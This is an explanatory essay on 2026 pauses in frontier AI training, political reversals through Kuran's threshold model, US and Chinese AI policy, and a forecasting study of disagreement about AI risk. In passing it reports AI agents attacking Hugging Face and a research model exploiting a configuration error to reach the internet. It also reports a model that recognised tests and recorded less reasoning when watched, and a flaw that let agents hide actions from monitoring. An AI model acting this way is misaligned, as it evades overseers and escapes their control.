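OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said it was pausing because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and because early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

The company halted reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. RL is the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The company also delayed its largest planned RL run, by a few weeks according to Rodriguez. Smaller training runs continued, as did some work on Astra that already met the new security rules.

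OpenAI said the stricter standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) put the computing cost of investigating the hack at $4 million to $15 million. That is little for a company of OpenAI's size, so lost time probably mattered more than the money.

Astra came out in early September. Rodriguez says safety testers had found that it could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. This didn't break any promise, since OpenAI had paused to secure its training systems, but it does show that OpenAI itself decided when to proceed.

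Anthropic was slowing down that summer too. On 2 September, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it had disclosed in late July. On 19 August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described the frontier as "sort of paused". It compared the situation to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but added that the AI companies had no formal agreement. Anthropic had not announced its pause by then, so unless the two companies spoke privately, OpenAI couldn't have counted on Anthropic to hold back.

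### Eleven days in September, and a shelved model

In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems and repaired the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October. For three weeks, anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements might have thought that training was still on hold.

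On 28 September, three days before the restart, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have structured safety documentation in place before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this, and it described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

Outsiders did get some access. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that they had not verified the repairs. The review is good evidence that outsiders can find problems a company has missed, but it didn't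 establish that OpenAI was ready to restart.

In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. By the next day GPT-6.2 Astra was among the newest models on Zvi's list, so OpenAI had released a successor within two months of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

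### Anthropic's delay from November to January

In November, Anthropic decided to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) gives January as the earliest start. Amodei said that no security incident caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

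The company used the time to protect its model weights from theft and to work on alignment. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

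Anthropic also adopted a rule that, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and a small first step towards the legally required wait of 60 to 90 days that he wants.

The size of that step depends on how often new models arrive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. If it finished a frontier model every 48 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of capabilities research 29% of the time, and researchers could use its predecessor in the meantime. A 60-day wait would be much stricter, because each model would already have a successor before researchers could use it. (Companies don't release models on the day they finish training them, so this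 is only a rough guide.)

### What the share listing had already disclosed

The sharpest criticism of the delay comes from Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog. Anthropic filed its prospectus for a stock market listing on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay. In the section on risks to investors, it disclosed that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". After the listing on 19 November, Amodei presented the same delay in his essay as an example of responsible leadership.

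Another question in the blog is how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened. No outsider saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone will decide when its security and alignment are good enough to begin. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness. Amodei writes that an evaluator could judge whether a piece of work counts as safety research, but his essay doesn't provide for anyone to check the 14 days or publish a log.

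The filing makes the delay less newsworthy but more believable. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did reschedule something, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks legal trouble. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* gives the stated purpose as preventing the theft of model weights and intellectual property. Any company might delay a project to protect its most valuable asset, even if it had no worries about losing control of AI. The headline's "halts" is also too strong, since Anthropic postponed a run that it had not yet started.

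In the same document, Anthropic warned that pauses could cost it revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but will not otherwise limit the pace of frontier development on its own. He also finds that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. On that reading, the six-week delay did not signal that Anthropic intended to leave the race.

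### What the companies released in the meantime

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for slower progress, then released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the company's listing.

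OpenAI launched Astra in September and GPT-6.2 by mid-November. It also launched GPT-6 Cyber in about the first week of November, according to a headline linked from Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical for hacking, and nearing that level had helped cause the August slowdown.

Tech Trenches concludes that the products that this quarter's sales depend on arrived on schedule. That conclusion is fair, but the on-time releases are weak evidence that the pauses had no effect. Companies had probably done most of the training for the autumn models before the later pauses began, and any effect of postponing pretraining from November to January would appear in 2027 models. Anthropic has also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse, and customers should notice that hold sooner.

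### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first promise by an AI company to require stronger safeguards for more capable models. The company has since weakened it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 without first defining its next safety level as fully as it had promised. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated", and the company later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for that level.

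In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had similarly said in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

By June Anthropic was asking for a different kind of pause. It said the world would benefit from being able to slow AI development or halt it temporarily (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments should set the rules. According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic argued that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. It said a useful pause would therefore have to cover well-resourced laboratories in several countries,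 on the same conditions and with effective verification. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse.

Anthropic dropped its pledge in February, yet it paused some training that summer and postponed pretraining in November, so it evidently could show restraint without a promise. But a firm promise gives rivals a reason to expect restraint before it happens, which a discretionary pause can't do. An announcement two weeks after the event comes too late to give them the confidence that an assurance game requires.

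### Two readings of the same record

The table lists the interruptions that the companies chose. It leaves out the suspension that the US government imposed on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 during the summer.

| Company | What it interrupted | How long | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June | The late release |
| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | Anthropic's later account |
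| OpenAI | RL on models meant for release | Two weeks, before 18 August | OpenAI's later account |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | A few weeks | OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's account, with the restart disclosed three weeks late |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended, but GPT-6.2 followed by 19 November | The missing release |
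| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks from November | The prospectus and Amodei's essay |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days | Anthropic's account |

People who doubt that the race is unstoppable can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down under heavy competition, and that both say it put them at a disadvantage. OpenAI said on 30 November that its September pause had hurt its competitive position, Yicai reports. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. If these accounts are even roughly right, companies can choose to stop racing, at least briefly.

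Sceptics reply that the interruptions were short, that each company decided for itself when to resume, and that no companies agreed to stop together. They add that caution can be good publicity. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's essay, but concedes that index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

Both readings are largely correct. The pauses show that competition doesn't always force companies to go at full speed, but they hardly test whether companies would still hold back if it meant a serious loss. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, and Anthropic's planned delay is about six weeks, so neither company stopped training long enough to be sure of losing its place. The Mythos delay was longer, but Anthropic could keep developing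 other models during it.

### Why one company's pause says little about a joint one

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as influencing when AI above a given capability level appears anywhere within a jurisdiction, so the date depends on the first company to reach that level. If the leader pauses alone, the frontier is delayed by the length of the pause or the leader's head start, whichever is shorter. A pause by a company in second place doesn't delay the frontier.

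Suppose three American companies, A, B and C, would reach some dangerous capability in 6, 7 and 8 months, and a Chinese company, D, would reach it in 15. D would then be nine months behind A, the midpoint of the 6 to 12 months that Amodei gives as the usual Chinese lag.

| Who pauses | Length of pause | First to arrive | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 months | A, in month 6 | None |
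| A | 3 months | B, in month 7 | 1 month |
| A, B and C | 3 months | A, in month 9 | 3 months |
| A, B and C | 12 months | D, in month 15 | 9 months |
| All four | 12 months | A, in month 18 | 12 months |

If Company A paused alone, it would lose first place and delay the danger by only a month, so its refusal to do so is weak evidence that it would refuse to pause with everyone else. Similarly, a company that stops for two weeks to repair its security may be acting entirely in its own interest, so its pause doesn't show that it would keep to a long agreement that required sacrifices.

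The table assumes that nobody else changes speed. But rivals might slow down if they had less of the leader's work to copy, which would make a lone pause more effective. If D were only three months behind, as Raschka's comparison of open-weight models suggests, a pause by the American companies could gain at most three months. Rodriguez adds that a lone pause will set a company back further as AI takes over AI research. Today a company that stops for a month falls about a month behind, but a rival with thousands of automated researchers might do several months' work in that time.

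A verified joint pause that covered every developer near the frontier would delay frontier development by the full length of the pause, and no developer would fall behind the others by taking part. It would also test the disputed question of whether competitors can keep an agreement when they can check on one another. Inspectors would need to know when each training run began, what the large clusters were doing, and whether the research for which developers claimed a safety exemption deserved it.

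The companies have only part of what this would take. The employees who asked for pacing tools in July wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", Fortune (2026) reports. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but Zvi finds that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property. METR was inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, a period that probably included the company's decision to delay pretraining. But its report was about how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's progress, and Tech Trenches says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

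OpenAI and Anthropic could run a modest trial without waiting for a treaty. They could postpone their next large training runs for the same six weeks and let the same evaluators read both companies' job logs. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI named no threshold, timeline or enforcer.

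## Sudden political reversals and what they say about locked-in trajectories

A joint pause needs somebody to enforce it, and governments are the obvious candidates. People who call the race unstoppable often answer that governments are committed to speed and will not change. Nearly everybody made a similar forecast about the communist governments of eastern Europe and was wrong. In *Now out of Never*, the economist Timur Kuran (1991) asks why the fall of communism there in 1989 surprised the region's rulers, their opponents and foreign experts alike.

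### How hidden opinions make a government look secure

Kuran argues that people hid their opinions. Someone who privately dislikes a government has good reason to keep quiet while few others complain. Each person's silence makes the others think they are alone, so the government looks much stronger than it is.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, had already turned this idea into a model. Let *x* be a person's private opinion, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition), and let *S* be the share of people who openly support the opposition. People gain something from standing with the crowd and something from being honest. In the simplest version of the formulas, supporting the government is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*), and supporting the opposition is worth *S* + *x*. A person will therefore speak out once

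*S* > 1 − *x*.

Someone with a private opinion of 0.8 joins the opposition when more than 20% of people already have. The benefits of a new government don't affect this decision, because Kuran assumes that one person's support has a negligible effect on whether the government falls.

A person's threshold is the share of people who must speak out before that person will join them. Granovetter (1978) used this idea to explain riots, and Kuran (1991) gives an example with ten people.

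| Situation | Thresholds (%) | Share who end up speaking out |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| One threshold falls from 20 to 10 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 90% |
| The same fall, but a third person's threshold is 30 | 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 20% |

At the start, only the person with a threshold of 0 speaks out. That makes 10%, and nobody else will join until the figure reaches 20%. If one person becomes slightly braver and needs only 10%, they join and raise the total to 20%, which is enough for the next person to join, and so on until nine of the ten have joined. In the last row, one other person is slightly more cautious, and the protest stops at two people.

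An observer could not tell these groups apart beforehand without knowing what people privately thought. In September 1977 the CIA judged Iran to be an island of stability, and 16 months later the Shah fled. Kuran adds that Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. As late as December, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

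People often come to believe that an event was inevitable only after it has happened. After a government collapses, people reveal grievances they had hidden, and some claim to have opposed it all along. Historians then have plenty of material to explain why it had to fall. But when pollsters asked East Germans a question from Kuran in early 1990, about three quarters said the revolution had completely surprised them.

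The model is hard to test because nobody can measure thresholds in advance. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) tested it on simulated populations and found that cascades were sweeping but rare. Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* describes an experiment with groups of 20 people, in which five committed dissenters were enough to convert the whole group but four had no effect. However, the volunteers only had to agree on a convention, such as a name for a face in a photograph, and nobody risked a job or a prison sentence by changing sides.

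### Four reversals and their causes

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. Congress and the public had turned against such programmes after an army nerve gas test in Utah apparently killed thousands of sheep in 1968. A review Nixon ordered in May 1969 found that germ weapons added little to the nuclear deterrent. His advisers also feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

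**Nuclear missiles in Europe, 1983 to 1987.** President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983, and in November Soviet negotiators walked out of missile talks as new American missiles arrived in Europe. On 8 December 1987, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted to cut military spending. Reagan had been shaken to learn that Soviet leaders really feared an American attack. Historians still argue over how much the American missiles contributed to the deal.

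**German nuclear power, 2011.** In October 2010 Angela Merkel's coalition extended the lives of Germany's reactors by an average of 12 years. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Within days Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors to shut down, and on 30 June parliament voted to close all of them by the end of 2022. The accident had not made German reactors more dangerous, but most Germans already disliked nuclear power, an earlier government had planned an exit, and Merkel's party faced a difficult state election two weeks after the accident.

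The Nation's *History Didn't Bring Down the Berlin Wall* traces the events of 1989 in Eastern Europe from marches in Hungary in the spring to Solidarity's victory in Poland's elections that summer. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. Students in Prague began demonstrating just over a week later, and one-party rule in Czechoslovakia ended that month. Gorbachev's refusal to send troops made protesting much safer. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran suggests that speed also helped, because a slower collapse might have given Soviet hardliners time to remove Gorbachev and use the army. The New York Review of Books notes that Poles tend to credit the Polish pope, while Germans and Hungarians credit the Hungarian communists who opened the border.

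Only eastern Europe closely fits Kuran's model. Nixon and Reagan changed course after persuading, or being persuaded by, a small number of officials, and neither needed a mass movement. Their cases are closer to that of AI if Geoffrey Irving is right that fewer than ten people could slow AI development by agreeing to do so.

Nixon's review took about six months, and Germany passed a law 111 days after the accident, but Reagan took nearly five years to move from confrontation to a treaty. A national halt to AI training could follow the German timetable and take effect quickly, since a company can stop a training run much sooner than it can dismantle a reactor. An agreement with China would probably take longer, as Reagan's treaty did. If Congress has only "maybe a year", as Hinton has warned, a reversal at Reagan's pace would come too late.

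### How often the impossible happens

The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured how often experts are wrong when they rule something out. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living. About 15% of the outcomes they said had no chance of happening did happen, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not.

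Sudden political reversals are a reason to doubt the claim that governments will never halt AI. Anna, the imaginary observer, thought a stop would cut the risk from 95% to 20%. If she raised her estimate of the chance of a stop from zero to 15%, her P(doom) would fall from 95% to about 84%.

But 15% is not an estimate of the chance that governments will halt AI, because Tetlock's questions mostly concerned ordinary matters such as elections, economic growth and defence spending, and typically offered three possible outcomes. A verified halt by two rival powers is much more specific. When the experts called something impossible, they were also still right about 85% of the time. Tetlock's figures are equally a reason to doubt campaigners who feel sure that Congress will act.

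### American policy since January 2025

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI, which had required companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove that provision. The night before, Senator Marsha Blackburn had abandoned a compromise with Ted Cruz, the provision's main supporter. Once it was clear that the provision would fail, Cruz voted to remove it too. Fewer senators therefore opposed the idea than the margin suggests, much as a crowd in Kuran's model includes people who joined late because others had.

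The vote still mattered, because California went on to require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the provision would have stopped it from enforcing those rules. In December 2025, Trump renewed the effort against state AI laws with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

In June 2026 he signed an order creating a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The government's temporary removal of Anthropic's models that summer was much stronger because it was compulsory, but it restricted the use of finished models, not the training of new ones.

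Trump's statements about AI changed faster than his policy in September. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that on the 13th he acknowledged the need for some regulation but gave no specifics. Hindustan Times' *‘Only control AI needs is high IQ President’* reports that he wrote the next day that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. On the 22nd he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence," although he was using the word as a new name for all AI. A week later he and six technology companies signed a White House accord in which the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

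He continued in the same way after his party lost the November elections. In *트럼프 "초지능은 황금. 100% 지지"…민주發 AI 규제론 견제*, 이 (2026) reports that he declared "100%" support for AI on 6 November. Speaking to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management.

Accounts of the Shenzhen speech differ on what kind of regulation the speaker opposed. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* has "any form of robust regulation", while VOA has "globalist regulation". Opposing "robust" regulation would rule out a strong American law, while opposing "globalist" regulation may rule out only international control.

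The table separates statements and promises from acts with legal force.

| Date | Event | Legal force | Likely effect on American AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Binding | Faster |
| July 2025 | Senate keeps state AI laws alive | Leaves states free to make binding laws | Slower |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Binding on federal officials | Faster |
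| June 2026 | Order on sharing models before release | Voluntary for companies | Slightly slower |
| Summer 2026 | Withdrawal of Anthropic models | Binding but temporary | Slower releases |
| 14 September 2026 | Trump rejects guardrails | None | None directly |
| 23 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar unveil a ban on superintelligence | None unless it becomes law | None yet |
| 25 September 2026 | Dialogue with China | None | None yet |
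| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | None | Depends on the companies |
| 3 November 2026 | Local votes against data centres | Mostly binding, but only locally | Slower construction |
| 15 November 2026 | Rule on Chinese use of chips abroad | Binding | None directly; aimed at China |
| 19 November 2026 | Understanding with Xi on military AI | None | None on training |

In almost two years, no federal act in the table capped the training of American frontier models. Many of the statements that drew headlines had no legal force, so there were far more reversals in speeches than in companies' legal obligations.

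### The agreements with Xi

Trump and Xi Jinping met twice in the autumn of 2026. After their September summit in Washington, the White House announced a channel for talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Xi said at the summit that AI must always remain under human control. Analysts told ABC News that the two countries shared an interest in avoiding catastrophe but were unlikely to cooperate substantially soon, because each saw AI as central to their rivalry.

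They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi proposed working together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA notes that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding covers more but is less formal.

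Neither meeting produced a limit on training, and the United States kept its restrictions on advanced chips. The meetings are evidence that the two governments can discuss loss of control, but weaker evidence that they are ready to prevent it.

China's binding rules mostly concern what AI produces. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots to the public have had to follow rules on content and, in many cases, submit to a security assessment. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated material. A government plan from August 2025 calls for AI to spread quickly through the economy. The government is evidently willing to control its AI companies, but it has not used that power to hold back capabilities.

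China's government can abandon a major policy quickly. Xi defended his strict "zero-COVID" policy at a Communist Party congress in October 2022. Protests spread through several cities in late November, and on 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions. The fast-spreading Omicron variant and the damage to the economy had already made the policy hard to sustain. This reversal is a reason not to treat China's position on AI as permanent. However, it involved lifting a restriction that was hurting the economy, while halting AI development would require imposing a new one.

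### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The strongest proposal in Congress comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that they unveiled it on 23 September, although MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) says Sanders introduced it on 3 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be forcibly dissolved. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the bill.

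The definition of superintelligence determines how much the ban would cover. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. That definition would also ban AGI, and perhaps some models already in use. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the version announced on 23 September covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. AGI might remain legal under that wording, at least until it became dangerous.

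The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere. This addresses the objection that foreign rivals would carry on, although Congress can't make China sign an agreement. The Los Angeles Times thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

### What the November elections changed

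On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands, according to an early count cited in *What the Democratic 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thought the party might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives.

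Hashim does not think AI decided many people's votes, except in certain local contests. But voters clearly favoured limits on data centres. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) counts at least 38 jurisdictions that approved bans or restrictions, while The Standard's *Tech backlash and diplomacy* reports that such measures passed in 46 of the 47 local votes decided. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity.

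These votes are among the few binding acts against the industry, but they restrict data centres, and many voters were worried about electricity bills and water. In Newsroom America's summary, the journalist Casey Newton points out that companies can move data centres to other states or countries. He adds that Congress never passed meaningful regulation of social media, despite the uproar after the 2016 election.

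Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, and he thinks Trump might sign it. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* is more cautious. It predicts hearings and document requests first, and warns that vetoes, Senate rules and disagreements among Democrats could stop many bills. The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026) reports that, the day after the election, Trump reminded people of his veto power.

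With Hashim's seat totals, a veto would make a bill much harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. A testing law might get that support, but a permanent ban on superintelligence would probably divide the Democrats.

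Under Kuran's model, the election could matter beyond the number of seats. A politician who privately worries about AI may have kept quiet for fear that the industry would fund an opponent. Leading the Future, an industry campaign group, lost in South Carolina, the only competitive contest it entered, and Hashim expects members of Congress to fear such groups less. In the model, less fear would lower several people's thresholds at once. That might start a cascade, or it might only bring out a few more critics, as in the last row of Kuran's example.

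Some politicians have already asked for much more than testing. Common Dreams reports that after Alexandr Wang's essay on 22 November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and said it "can't wait until 2027". Her demand shows the idea has supporters in the new majority, but she has no power to enact it.

### Why surprises are weak evidence for a halt

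People remember the revolutions that succeeded, but others failed. In eastern Europe alone, Soviet troops crushed risings in East Berlin in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. On 4 June 1989, the day Poles voted for Solidarity, Chinese soldiers were clearing protesters from Tiananmen Square. Popular demands for change also fail in democracies. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook school in Connecticut. Polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on gun buyers, yet four months later a bill to expand them won only 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed.

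OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a shock that might have changed AI policy, but by late November Congress had still passed no law to restrain frontier development. Germany had settled its debate over nuclear power in less time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since nobody died in the attack and Merkel controlled a parliamentary majority. But it suggests that a frightening incident won't necessarily produce a law, even when many people already want one.

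The successful reversals show that confident predictions about what governments will never do have often been wrong, so the claim that the AI race is unstoppable remains unproven. They don't prove that every policy can change in time, and a halt could still be unlikely. Someone who can't predict the next turn in American policy has no better reason to expect a pause than to expect a government project to build superintelligence faster.

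Policy often turns towards acceleration. Governments at the 2023 summit in Britain focused on the dangers of frontier AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. Merkel reversed German nuclear policy twice within a year, first to keep the reactors open for longer and then to close them.

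Sudden political reversals are a particular problem for a halt, which must survive every later change of government. Suppose that the United States and China each have a 10% chance per year of abandoning an agreement, independently of each other. The chance that both would still be in it after ten years is 0.81¹⁰, or about 12%. If each country's yearly chance of leaving were only 2%, the agreement would have about a 67% chance of lasting ten years. The volatility that might allow leaders to agree on a halt could therefore also end it, unless the agreement gave both sides strong reasons to stay. The INF Treaty lasted 31 years, through the collapse of the Soviet Union and five changes of American president, before the United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it.

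## Surveys and structured debates: which disagreements separate informed observers

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, paid 22 well-informed people to debate AI risk for eight weeks. At the start, the typical estimate of the risk in one half of the group was 250 times that in the other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the debate changed these estimates little.

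### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for a crux together.

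The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

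The debate accounted for little of the small change in estimates. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between the groups either, since each could accurately summarise the other's best arguments.

The two groups agreed about more than their estimates suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 somebody will have developed AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Both figures fall slightly short of the claim that such AI is inevitable. The sceptics and the concerned participants also gave similar chances, 30% and 40% respectively, that AI will severely harm humanity within the next thousand years.

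The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed mainly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

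One sceptic with a low P(doom) wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. Someone's P(doom) is therefore a poor guide to whether they want to slow AI down.

### How little the best crux would help

Participants and researchers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them questions that would be answered by 2030, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising. The best crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

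Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the answer were yes, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would grow to 30.3 points. If it were no, Yael would come down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2. Their combined forecast gave a yes a probability of 22.2%, so the expected gap is

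0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points.

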